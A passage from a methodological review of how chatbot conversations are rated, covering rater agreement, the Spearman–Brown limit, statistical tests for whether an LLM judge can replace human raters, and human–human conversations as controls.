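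Even with a correlation of 0.969, the ratings can still be wrong about particular chatbots. When Ji and colleagues tested every pair of chatbots for a significant difference, the two runs led to the same conclusion for 82% of the pairs. Each average came from more than 100 conversations, and the chatbots ranged from fairly good to very poor. Results would likely be less stable with fewer conversations or with chatbots of similar quality.

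### Who should rate

*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) uses the same 400 conversations to test how much ratings depend on whether the rater took part in the conversation. It compares the students' ratings of their own conversations with ratings from 32 paid annotators, 8 other students and 3 chatbot developers.

For overall quality, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.23 between the participants and the paid annotators. It was only 0.29 between paid annotators, so taking part in the conversation explains little of the disagreement. Taking part made more difference to ratings of consistency, where alpha was 0.20 between participants and annotators and 0.36 between annotators. Finch and colleagues recommend using outside readers to rate qualities like consistency, and suggest that they judge these more objectively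 because they are less involved.

The choice of raters had less effect on comparisons between chatbots. Participants, outside students and paid annotators found similar differences between the chatbots when they used 1-to-5 ratings, but their results were less similar when they chose between two conversations. The developers saw much larger differences than anyone else, but there were only three of them, so this may not be true of developers in general.

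Experts can also be stricter than ordinary users while ranking chatbots in nearly the same order. Ji and colleagues cite figures from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition, in which employees' and customers' scores correlated at 0.93 but the employees' scores were 20% lower on average. The choice of group therefore matters mainly for claims about absolute quality.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowdworkers and judge models rate the same 200 conversations. In each, one speaker described a personal problem and a person replied with support. The conversations came from four collections, each with its own questions, 21 in all. Three communication experts, who also co-wrote the paper, answered every question independently. Most of the crowdworkers' ratings came with the collections.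 The main judge model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its prompt included three examples with expert scores for each collection. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave similar results.

The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily than small ones. The median was 0.58 between two experts and 0.60 between the judge model and the experts' median rating. For the crowdworkers and the experts' median rating it was 0.33. These medians hide large differences between questions:

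| What the question was about | Two experts (median of three pairs) | Judge model and experts | Crowdworkers and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Expressing an understanding of their feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
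| Being easy to understand | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The judge model agreed with the experts mainly on questions where the experts agreed with each other. Across the 21 questions, the correlation between these two kinds of agreement was 0.67. The experts agreed most about things visible in the text, such as whether a reply asked a question or gave advice, and less about whether it showed understanding. The judge model did worst on whether a reply dismissed emotions. The experts agreed moderately on this question, so it had a reasonably clear answer, but the judge model mostly missed it. For anyone looking for harmful replies, this failure matters more than the judge model's good median result.

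The crowdworkers were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter said that everyone wishes things were different. The experts found this dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something that happens to everybody. One crowdworker agreed, but three others saw the remark as validation, encouragement to say more or a sign of understanding.

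The crowdworkers were not necessarily worse raters than the experts. In one collection, the people who had shared their problems also rated the replies they received. On six questions, such as whether the reply made them feel understood, the crowdworkers' ratings were closer to theirs (median kappa 0.33) than the experts' were (0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowdworkers may both have inflated their scores to be polite. Even so, a judge model that matches the experts measures how well a reply follows professional standards, not how it made the recipient feel.

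### The limit that noise sets

Averaging several people's ratings cancels out part of their individual error, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose each rating is the sum of the conversation's real quality and a random error, and that the ratings of any two people have a correlation of r. Then r is also the share of the variation in one person's ratings that comes from real quality. In the average of k people's ratings, the variation from real quality stays the same but the variation from errors is k times smaller. The share that comes from real quality, known as the reliability R, is therefore

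R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With r = 0.4 and five raters, R is 2 / 2.6, or 0.77. An evaluator that measured real quality perfectly would have a correlation of √R with the average, which is 0.88. It could not do better, because the rest of the variation in the average is the raters' error. One more human rater, as noisy as the others, would have a correlation of √(r · R). These are the results for r = 0.4:

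| Number of raters in the average | Reliability of the average | Correlation of a perfect evaluator | Correlation of one more human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

An evaluator that has a correlation of 0.6 with human ratings may therefore be nearly perfect if each rating comes from a single person, or about as good as one person if each rating is an average of ten people's. By the same formula, a correlation of about 0.62 between individuals is enough to produce the correlation of 0.95 between the two halves of Liu and colleagues' rater group.

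The last column shows how much a judge model gains when researchers compare it with the average of all the raters but compare the raters only in pairs, as in the voice benchmark. If five people's ratings have correlations of 0.40 with one another, a judge model exactly as noisy as they are will have a correlation of 0.55 with their average, which makes it look much better than a person. The fair standard for "as good as a person" is the correlation of one rater with the average of the other four, which is 0.54.

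Kumar and colleagues' main result has this problem because they compared single experts with each other but compared the judge model with the median of three. If any two experts' ratings correlate at 0.58, a fourth expert's ratings should correlate at roughly 0.68 with the average of the other three. This estimate is approximate because the study used kappa and a median rather than a correlation and an average. Still, it suggests that the judge model's 0.60 was somewhat below a typical expert's score rather than slightly above it.

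### Testing whether a judge model can replace a person

Leave-one-out comparison measures human raters and the judge model against the same reference. Researchers set one rater aside, compare both that rater and the judge model with the remaining raters, and repeat this for every rater.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical test. For each conversation, they calculate how closely the judge model and the left-out person each match the remaining raters. For labels, the measure is the share of those raters who gave the same label. For scores, it is the typical size of the difference. Then they calculate two proportions:

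- ρ_judge is the share of conversations on which the judge model did at least as well as the person.
- ρ_person is the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge model.

Ties count towards both. The judge model wins against that person if ρ_judge is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of using a program. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 when the raters are crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. The judge model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters after a correction for running several tests at once.

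Suppose three people have rated 100 conversations, and Anna is the one left out. The judge model matches the other two better than she does on 15 conversations, she does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so ρ_judge is 0.80 and ρ_person is 0.85. With an ε of 0.2, the judge model wins against Anna, even though she did better more often. With an ε of 0.1, it does not win, because the result is not significant. A pass therefore means that the judge model is not much worse than a person, where ε sets how much worse it can be.

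Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten data sets. On nine of them, at least one model passed the test with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbots' conversations with a user. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the experts on 68% of the comparisons, and the experts agreed with one another on 66%. These figures would usually be taken to mean that GPT-4o was as good as an expert, but with a plain prompt it did not beat any of the three experts. This doesn't prove that it was worse, because most of the comparisons had ratings from only two experts, so the test had little data.

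The test is awkward to use when many people rate a few conversations each, as crowdworkers usually do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to this situation. The adapted test draws three human ratings for each conversation and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three with the judge model's rating and recalculates alpha. It repeats this on several hundred random resamples of the data. The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples.

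The researchers tested 18 models, many of them from 2026, on 20 data sets of text, images, sound and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations when the prompt told them to reason step by step. The number rose to 95 when the researchers counted the best of up to five prompts for each model, though trying more prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. The data set mattered more than the model or the prompt. On the Loneliness data set, people agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one person with any of the models reduced alpha to 0.61 or less.

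One of the image collections came with known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But a pass means very little when people hardly agree with one another. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, and the researchers recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The test also cannot detect mistakes that the model and the raters share.

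### When disagreement is not error

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that people differ only because of random error. If they hold different opinions, asking more of them makes the average more precise, but the average may not match anyone's view. Suppose 60% of people find a joke harmless and 40% find it offensive. The majority label is "harmless" however many people vote, and a judge model that always gives the majority answer looks perfect even though 40% of people disagree with it about this joke.

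Omar and colleagues found a case like this in DICES-350, a data set of chatbot conversations that people from different backgrounds rated for safety. Four models, each with its best prompt, passed the test when all the raters were included. The researchers then ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma-3-12B, one of the smaller models, passed in every group. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed among Latinx raters, which the overall result did not show. The evidence is not very strong, because agreement among all the raters was only 0.20, the lowest level at which the researchers recommend the test.

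A single rater can also consider more than one answer reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice, where the rater has to pick one answer, with letting the rater mark every answer that seems reasonable, which can include both "yes" and "no". Forced choice loses information when a rater finds both answers reasonable. Suppose ten people have to decide whether a reply is flattering, and they split five to five. Perhaps five are sure that it is and five are sure that it isn't, or all ten think it could go either way and picked an answer arbitrarily. The votes are the same, but in the second case the raters agree completely, and it makes no sense to penalise a judge model for either answer.

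Not every disagreement between raters reflects a legitimate opinion. The workers in Ji and colleagues' study who rated garbled, random replies about as highly as real ones were probably not paying attention. Averaging the ratings can still be fine when an evaluator only has to rank chatbots for a general audience, because it then needs to match the general view. For labels such as "offensive" or "unsafe", keeping the individual ratings and checking the evaluator against each group of raters is safer. Asking some people to rate the same conversations again a few weeks later would also help separate carelessness from real disagreement, because careless answers tend to change more than firm opinions do.

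## Human ratings of human–human and human–bot conversations

A chatbot's average rating of 4 out of 5 is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would have scored in its place. Several studies have therefore had people rate human–human and human–bot conversations in the same way, or nearly the same way. Human partners usually score higher than chatbots, but the size of the difference, and sometimes which of them scores higher, depends on how the researchers set up the comparison.

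### A person in the chatbot's place

Adiwardana and colleagues had raters judge whether the chatbot Meena's replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. They collected conversations between humans as well as conversations with chatbots. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to someone who says they love tennis, but it isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. The final score is the average of the percentages of sensible and specific replies. Sensibleness alone would be too easy to score well on, since a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" reached 70%.

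The human score comes from 100 text conversations among 21 volunteers from the company, with one person in each conversation taking the chatbot's place. That person's replies made sense 97% of the time and were specific 75% of the time, for an average of 86%. The best version of Meena averaged 79%. Mitsuku, an older chatbot, averaged 56%, with 72% for sensibleness and 40% for specificity. The human score also depends on the task, since people averaged 82% in another test where they wrote single replies to fixed openings of one to three turns.

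The seven-point gap between people and Meena is less certain than it looks. Company volunteers held the human conversations, while paid online workers talked to Meena. The online workers labelled Meena's replies as they chatted, whereas five outside raters labelled the human replies by majority vote. Voting alone can raise a score. Suppose every rater has an 80% chance of finding a given reply sensible. One rater will mark 80% of the replies as sensible, but a majority of five will do so for 94%. The comparison between people and Mitsuku is fairer, because company volunteers talked to Mitsuku too and five outside raters voted on its replies.

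See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, used the same raters and the same questions for both kinds of conversation. Online workers received a short invented personality and chatted for six turns with either another worker or one of 28 versions of a chatbot. Then they answered questions about their partner, including whether it was a bot or a human. These are some of the average answers on scales from 1 to 4:

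| Question | Human partner | Best chatbot version |
|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable the partner was to talk to | 3.31 | 3.07 |
| How interesting the conversation was | 3.23 | 3.06 |
| How well the partner paid attention | 3.64 | 3.37 |
| How natural the partner's English was | 3.66 | 3.73 |
| How likely the partner was to be human | 3.40 | 2.73 |

The right-hand column overstates how well the chatbots did, because it takes the highest of 28 averages in each row, and the highest is partly luck. It also combines scores from different versions. The most enjoyable version scored only 2.42 on seeming human. It came close to people on enjoyment by learning to ask questions more often than people do, in about 66% of its replies compared with 29% of people's replies in the PersonaChat conversations used as training data.

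The human scores also help distinguish the chatbot's effect on ratings from the task's. See and colleagues suspect that some workers rated how interesting the task was, rather than how interesting their partner was. Two strangers discussing invented hobbies for six turns may not be able to have a fascinating conversation. A chatbot's 3.06 should therefore be compared with the 3.23 people got on this task, not with the maximum score of 4.

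### Single replies and whole conversations

Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, had new raters read some of the conversations that Adiwardana and colleagues had released. Their collection, called FED, contains 40 conversations with Meena, 44 with Mitsuku and 40 between two people. Five online workers rated each one. They did not know who or what had written the replies, because the researchers had replaced every name with "System". Each worker first rated three separate replies, then read the whole conversation and rated that. The overall ratings run from 1 to 5 and the others in this table from 1 to 3:

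| | Mitsuku | Meena | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single replies** | | | |
| Overall | 3.81 | 4.19 | 3.85 |
| Interesting | 2.30 | 2.58 | 2.35 |
| Specific | 2.48 | 2.74 | 2.56 |
| **Whole conversations** | | | |
| Overall | 3.10 | 4.11 | 4.60 |
| Coherent | 2.20 | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Discusses topics in depth | 1.80 | 2.28 | 2.78 |
| Likeable | 2.10 | 2.61 | 2.97 |

Meena scored higher than the human on single replies but lower on whole conversations. The change was even larger for Mitsuku, which scored almost the same as the human on single replies but 1.5 points lower on whole conversations.

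Some faults only appear over several replies. In about a third of the conversations with an earlier version of Meena, the chatbot began to repeat itself towards the end. In one, it kept saying that it would love to go to Japan, which would have been a good reply if given once. A rater who sees three replies from a conversation can easily miss this repetition. A plain reply can also keep a conversation going by giving the other person room to talk, and Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that a weaker reply can sometimes lead to a better conversation. The detailed ratings fit this explanation, since Meena was nearly as coherent as the human but went into much less depth.

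However, the choice of replies may have caused part of the reversal. Mehri and Eskenazi describe the three replies as hand-selected in one place and randomly sampled in another. If somebody picked them by hand, their average ratings may not represent the other replies. Adiwardana and colleagues had labels for every reply, and in their data the human did better than Meena, although the questions and raters were different.

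The ratings of whole conversations may also overstate people's lead over chatbots. In the human–human conversations, the speaker's partner knew they were talking to a person and may have made more of an effort. Raters were supposed to judge only the speaker in the chatbot's place, but it is easier to seem likeable and go into depth with a willing partner.

The raters also agreed less than the published figures suggest. For the overall ratings, the correlation between one rater and the average was 0.82 for replies and 0.83 for conversations. Before calculating these correlations, the researchers dropped the rating furthest from the average if it was more than half a standard deviation away. The furthest of five ratings is always that far away unless all five are identical, so they dropped a rating every time the raters disagreed at all.

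Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, found that a reply's position in the conversation also matters. They took a negotiation exercise from a company that trains communication skills and had a fine-tuned Llama 3 model write an alternative to each of 23 scripted replies. Thirty-eight people rated both versions. Average overall quality did not differ significantly, but the human-written replies improved over the conversation while the model's got worse. The gap shifted by 0.029 points per turn in favour of the script, which adds up to about 0.6 points on a five-point scale from the first turn to the last. A comparison of only the first few turns could therefore have come out differently from one of the last few. The script was a polished best-practice version rather than live conversation, so the study doesn't show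 how a person would do without preparation.

FED's human raters scored Meena above people on single replies but below people on whole conversations. An automatic evaluator that matched either set of ratings perfectly would reproduce that set's ranking and pass validation at that level, but only one that matched the whole-conversation ratings could show whether people or chatbots hold better conversations.

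### How the FED metric works

Mehri and Eskenazi used these ratings to test an automatic evaluator, also called FED. It relies on DialoGPT, a language model trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit, to play the user. The evaluator doesn't ask DialoGPT for a score. It calculates how likely DialoGPT would be to respond to the chatbot with certain ready-made comments, such as "Wow! Very interesting." or "That's really boring." The score for a reply is

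score = Σ D(c + r, pᵢ) − Σ D(c + r, nᵢ)

where c is the conversation so far, r is the reply, the pᵢ are positive comments and the nᵢ are negative ones. D is the logarithm of the probability that DialoGPT would make the comment next. Suppose there is one comment of each kind, and DialoGPT gives the positive one a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the negative one a probability of 1 in 10,000. The logarithms are −6.9 and −9.2, so the score is 2.3. If the probabilities were the other way round, it would be −2.3. To score a whole conversation, the evaluator leaves out r and looks at what DialoGPT would say at the end.

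Each of the 18 qualities has up to four positive and four negative comments. Some have only negative comments, because people may complain that a reply is irrelevant but hardly ever remark that it is relevant. The overall score is the average of the scores for the qualities. The method needs no reference reply and no training on human ratings, although the researchers adjusted the comments using 10 of the conversations.

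The overall scores from the best of four versions of DialoGPT had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.209 for single replies and 0.443 for whole conversations. Among separate qualities, discussing topics in depth had the highest correlation, at 0.52. The correlation for consistency was never above 0.12. Mehri and Eskenazi think this is because Reddit users often react to boring remarks but seldom point out that someone has contradicted an earlier statement.

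The ratings vary more for whole conversations, where the averages for the three sources range from 3.10 to 4.60, than for single replies, where they range from 3.81 to 4.19. This wider spread raises the correlation by itself, so the higher correlation for whole conversations doesn't necessarily mean that the evaluator makes smaller errors there. An evaluator could achieve a fair part of that correlation just by scoring Mitsuku's conversations below the others.

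### What a matched control needs

Most existing collections of human conversation are unsuitable as a control, because people bring different tasks to chatbots than to other people. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and Leitner (2024), in *From Human-to-Human to Human-to-Bot Conversations in Software Engineering*, studied 180 conversations that 24 software engineers had with ChatGPT at work. In about a third, the engineers wanted ChatGPT to write or change something, such as code. They might ask a colleague how to solve the same problem, but would be less likely to expect finished code.

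In the human conversations, one person should also take the chatbot's role and follow the same instructions, because in a chat between equals both people talk about themselves and ask for things, while a chatbot mostly responds. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used this design in two experiments on emotional support. Participants were randomly assigned to describe a recent emotional experience to either a chatbot or another participant in a five-minute text chat. Both kinds of listener were instructed to be supportive and empathetic.

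The conversations should also be about equally long. Greetings and goodbyes take up more of a short conversation, and Adiwardana and colleagues suspect that this helped two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, which handle greetings and goodbyes well. Lu and colleagues' results are another reason to match the length. The interface can also reveal that a partner is a chatbot. Mitsuku sometimes sent pictures, and the volunteers occasionally described them in the text, so a rater could tell at once.

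Even with random assignment, the two groups can end up different if some conversations fail. A conversation between two people is lost if either stops writing, while a chatbot conversation has only one person who can quit. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, about 89% of the chatbot conversations remained after exclusions, compared with roughly 78% of the human ones. If the missing conversations were mostly bad, the remaining ones make human conversation look better than it is. Researchers should therefore report how many conversations they lost in each group.

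Shi and colleagues' experiments also show why it helps to hide from raters which conversations involve a chatbot. Before the chat, participants said whether they would rather talk to a chatbot or a person. Those who got a chatbot found it more empathetic if they had wanted one. But a judge model's empathy scores for the chatbots' replies showed no difference between participants who had wanted a chatbot and those who hadn't, so the preference apparently changed how participants experienced the replies rather than the replies themselves.

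Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* that it is hard to hide whether a partner is a person or a bot. Students played an online game with either another student or GPT-5. One player described an abstract figure and the other picked it out of a grid, and they swapped roles over 50 rounds. The researchers assigned partners at random, gave people and GPT-5 the same instructions, called the other player only "partner" and made students wait for GPT-5 as if the program were looking for a person. Even so, 83% of those who played with GPT-5 thought their partner was an AI, compared with 12% of those who played with a person.

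In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to write short descriptions and compare the figures to familiar things, as people do. This time, 59% of its partners took it for a human, compared with 84% for human partners. Students still rated human partners as more helpful and adaptable, so the first version's artificial style can't have been the only reason for GPT-5's lower ratings.

The main studies compare as follows:

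| Study | Who took part | Did they know what their partner was? | Who gave the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adiwardana and colleagues | Company volunteers with people, online workers with Meena | Yes | Outside raters for people, the chat partner for Meena |
| Mehri and Eskenazi | A selection of the same conversations | Yes | Outside raters without names |
| See and colleagues | Online workers in both groups | No | The chat partner |
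| Shi and colleagues | Participants assigned at random | Yes | The chat partner |
| Jones and colleagues | Students assigned at random | No, but most recognised GPT-5's default style | The chat partner |

None of them combines random assignment with outside human raters for both kinds of conversation. That combination would be best for validating an automatic evaluator, because outside raters, like the evaluator, work only from the transcript.

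### How people write to chatbots

The human partner's behaviour is the hardest thing to match between the two kinds of conversation. People write differently when they believe they are talking to a program, so the program receives different messages. Adiwardana and colleagues note, for example, that people occasionally say odd things to a chatbot to test its limits. An evaluator might then find more strange or evasive replies in the chatbot conversations only because the chatbot received more odd messages.

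*A comparison between human–human online conversations and human–chatbot conversations* (Hill, Ford and Farreras, 2015) examined 100 instant-message conversations between people and 100 between people and Cleverbot. People sent Cleverbot more messages than they sent each other, but those messages were shorter, used a less varied vocabulary and contained more swearing. Cleverbot often made little sense, so these habits may not carry over to current language models. People may also have had different reasons for talking to Cleverbot than for talking to each other.

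In a more recent study of customer service, *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) compared what customers wrote to human agents with what they wrote to a chatbot based on a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as the judge, scored the messages from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness, 5.3% higher on grammar and 1.4% higher on variety of vocabulary. The two sets of messages did not differ significantly in how informative, clear or emotional they were.

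Zhang and Yu don't report checking the judge's scores against human ratings, and they publish only relative differences in the scores. They describe the messages to the chatbot as shorter, but length isn't one of the six qualities. It's also unclear whether the chatbot and the human agents handled the same kinds of problems. If simple requests went to the chatbot and complicated ones to people, the requests could explain some of the difference.

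PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports an experiment that avoids this problem by changing only what people believed about their partner. Each participant talked to the same chatbot twice, once as "Chatbot D12" and once as a human research assistant called "Sam", in random order. The chatbot asked about topics such as health, work and personal goals. People wrote longer answers to "Sam" and felt that they had revealed more. Believing that the partner is human is therefore enough to change how people write.

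In Jones and colleagues' game, by contrast, people wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, perhaps because GPT-5's descriptions were long. Two students used about 20 words per description at the start and 6 at the end, while two copies of GPT-5 used 58 and then 56. Since people write more to chatbots in some situations and less in others, no single correction can remove the effect from every comparison.

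The game also shows that a conversation with a chatbot can go poorly even when the chatbot is good at the task. By the last ten rounds, two students picked the right figure 93% of the time and two copies of GPT-5 did so 99% of the time, but a student paired with GPT-5 managed only about 70%. GPT-5 mostly described figures by their geometry, while people compared them to things like an ice skater, and the mixed pairs had trouble settling on shared descriptions.

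One way around the problem is to give people and chatbots the same messages to answer, as Adiwardana and colleagues did with their fixed openings. This makes the comparison fair for single replies but removes the back-and-forth of a conversation. Another is to hide the partner's identity as well as possible, ask participants afterwards whether they think it was a person or a chatbot, and report the results separately for those who guessed wrong. These groups are not random either, since people who mistook GPT-5 for a human may have had unusually good conversations with it.

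Whether to correct for users behaving differently with chatbots depends on the study's question. For example, an evaluator might find more flattery in chatbot conversations because users more often show chatbots their poems and ask for praise. A study of what people encounter in everyday use should include this effect. But if the study asks whether chatbots flatter more than a person would in the same situation, the effect distorts the comparison, and people in the control conversations need to be shown the same poems.

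### Baseline, target or upper limit

Researchers use human scores as a baseline, which shows what happens without a chatbot; as a target, which a developer wants to reach; or as an upper limit, which is supposed to be the best possible score. Adiwardana and colleagues use theirs as both a target and an upper limit. They call the human scores "upperbound estimates" and describe the human average of 86% as potentially within Meena's reach.

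A human baseline has to come from people in a role similar to the chatbot's. A stranger paid to chat for a few minutes is a reasonable comparison for a chatbot that entertains people for a few minutes, but not for one that takes the place of a doctor or a close friend. The behaviour in the baseline doesn't have to be ideal, so the rate at which strangers flatter each other is a fair comparison for a chatbot's rate even if everyone would prefer less flattery.

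The scores that human conversations receive are a sensible target only if the aim is to resemble people. See and colleagues' most enjoyable chatbot asked questions more than twice as often as people did. If it had asked them at the human rate, it would probably have been more human-like but less enjoyable. For faults such as flattery or false statements, matching the average person may also be too low a target.

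There is little reason to treat the human score as an upper limit. The volunteers in the Meena study were specific in only 75% of their replies, so a chatbot could score well above them. Chatbots have already passed people on some measures. Shi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI-written replies scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than human ones for short expressions of empathy. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random AI reply would beat a random human one about 65% of the time. They also cite studies in which outside raters preferred the AI's replies even to those of doctors and professional supporters.

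Most of that research compared short messages from an undisclosed source. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, where people knew what they were talking to, the chatbots did clearly better only with participants who had wanted a chatbot. Participants who had wanted a person rated the chatbot's empathy no higher than others rated the human listeners', but not significantly lower, and they were somewhat more satisfied with the chatbot. The human listeners were other participants, and the study mentions no special training, so these results provide little evidence about how a chatbot compares with a friend or a therapist.

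Validating an automatic evaluator requires human ratings to establish which conversations are better. A test that simply required human conversations to score higher would fail an evaluator that agreed with the raters on FED's single replies, because the raters did not score the human replies higher.

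## Running the automatic evaluator on both kinds of conversation

Human conversations are a good control for an automatic evaluator only if the evaluator makes about the same errors on them as on chatbot conversations. Several studies suggest that it often does not.

### What the control corrects

Take an evaluator that labels each conversation as flattering or not. Its sensitivity is the share of the truly flattering conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of the others that it leaves unflagged. If p is the true share of flattering conversations, the share it flags will be

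observed rate = sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p)

The first part consists of correct flags and the second of false alarms. The same equation can be written as

observed rate = p · (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

The last term doesn't depend on how common flattery is. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for human and chatbot conversations, this term cancels out when researchers subtract one observed rate from the other:

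observed difference = true difference · (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 2% of human conversations and 12% of chatbot conversations contain flattery, and the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 for each kind. It will flag 11.6% of the human conversations and 19.6% of the chatbot ones. The figure for human conversations is almost six times too high, but the difference of 8 points is fairly close to the true difference of 10. Error rates that are the same for both kinds of conversation shrink the difference, so they can hide a real difference but can't create a false one. They distort ratios much more. Flattery is six times as common in the chatbot conversations, but the evaluator's figures make it look only 1.7 times as common.

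The control stops working if the evaluator makes more false alarms on one kind of conversation. The table shows what happens if specificity falls to 0.8 for chatbot conversations alone, perhaps because the evaluator mistakes ordinary chatbot politeness for flattery:

| | Human conversations | Chatbot conversations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 2% | 12% | 10 points |
| Observed, with equal errors | 11.6% | 19.6% | 8 points |
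| Observed, with specificity of 0.8 for chatbots | 11.6% | 28.4% | 16.8 points |

The observed difference has doubled, although the conversations are the same. If chatbots flattered in only 2% of conversations, as people do, the evaluator would still flag 21.4% of the chatbot conversations and report a false difference of almost 10 points.

When the fault is rare, a drop in sensitivity distorts the comparison much less than a drop in specificity. If sensitivity rather than specificity fell to 0.8 for the chatbot conversations, the observed difference would only fall from 8 points to 6.8. Researchers who look for rare faults should therefore pay particular attention to false alarms and compare the evaluator's labels with human labels in each group separately.

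### Strangers' conversations and customer calls

Züfle and colleagues ran the same judge models on CANDOR's 1,636 conversations between strangers and on the flight-booking calls. The CANDOR speakers had agreed to talk for at least 25 minutes. The researchers combined the speakers' survey answers, including those about enjoyment and success, into a score from 0 to 1.

Four models then rated each conversation from 0 to 10. Three could take either the recording or a transcript as input, and the fourth could take only a transcript. The highest rank correlation with the speakers' scores was 0.32, for Phi-4-Multimodal when it was given the recording and wrote a summary before rating the conversation. Using recordings didn't always help. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had a correlation of 0.24 from transcripts and only 0.09 from recordings. These figures are a little high because the researchers tried several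 prompts and reported the best one for each model and format.

The conversations may have been too similar to produce higher correlations. The researchers classed 1,510 of them as moderately successful, 91 as highly successful and only 35 as unsuccessful. Asking the models to choose the better of two conversations did not improve the results overall. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 chose whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time.

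The second set, the Voice Arena Goal Dataset, contains the 200 flight calls. For each task, an average of four raters made pairwise comparisons of the calls to the human agent and to AI systems from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Inworld. They judged which agent had handled the task better and which had sounded more human. After leaving out ties, the researchers had 260 pairs for the first question and 299 for the second. The table shows how often some of the judge models agreed with the majority of the raters:

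| | Handled the task better | Sounded more human |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater, compared with the others | 84.2% | 86.7% |
| Always choosing the shorter call | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, transcript | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, transcript | 52.2% | 54.2% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, recording | 49.5% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, recording | 38.4% | 37.9% |

The researchers tested nine combinations of model and format. None did better than always choosing the shorter call on the first question, and only Phi-4 with recordings did so on the second. Phi-4 had been the best judge of the strangers' conversations, but its answers about the tasks were no better than chance, so its results on human conversations were a poor predictor of how well it would judge the calls. All of these models are fairly small, and a stronger one might do better on both sets.

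Qwen3-Omni-30B did worse than chance on the flight calls, and length may be part of the reason. Strangers talk for longer when they are getting on well, so the longer conversation in CANDOR was usually the more successful one. With the flight calls, the shorter one was usually better. A judge model that tends to reward length would therefore gain accuracy on CANDOR and lose it on the calls. Züfle and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

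Each task gives ten possible pairs of calls, four of which include the human agent. The accuracy figures cover all the pairs together, so they don't show whether the judge models tended to overrate the AI systems or the human agent. Researchers would need to know this to use the human agent's calls as a control.

### Why a shared scale does not make a judge more accurate

Different judge models use the 0-to-10 scale differently. Züfle and colleagues propose correcting this with a fixed set of 32 CANDOR conversations for which human scores exist. Anyone who wants to use a new judge model runs it on these 32 conversations first. Then they stretch and shift its scores until the average and the spread match the human ones:

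new score = μₕ + (σₕ / σₘ) · (old score − μₘ)

Here μₕ and σₕ are the average and standard deviation of the human scores, and μₘ and σₘ are those of the model scores. Suppose the human scores have an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, while the model scores have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A model score of 7 then becomes 9, and a 3 becomes 7.

The researchers tested this method by measuring how far, on average, they would have to move a model's scores to give them the same distribution as the human scores. On CANDOR conversations outside the set of 32, the distance fell from 0.69 to 0.48. A slightly more complicated way of choosing the stretch and shift reduced it to 0.41. Using 128 conversations instead of 32 gave about the same results.

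This makes the averages of different judge models easier to compare, but it can't improve their judgement. It keeps the conversations in the same order, so the rank correlation with human scores and the accuracy on pairs don't change. A judge model could even have exactly the right distribution of scores and be useless, for example if it assigned the human scores to the conversations at random.

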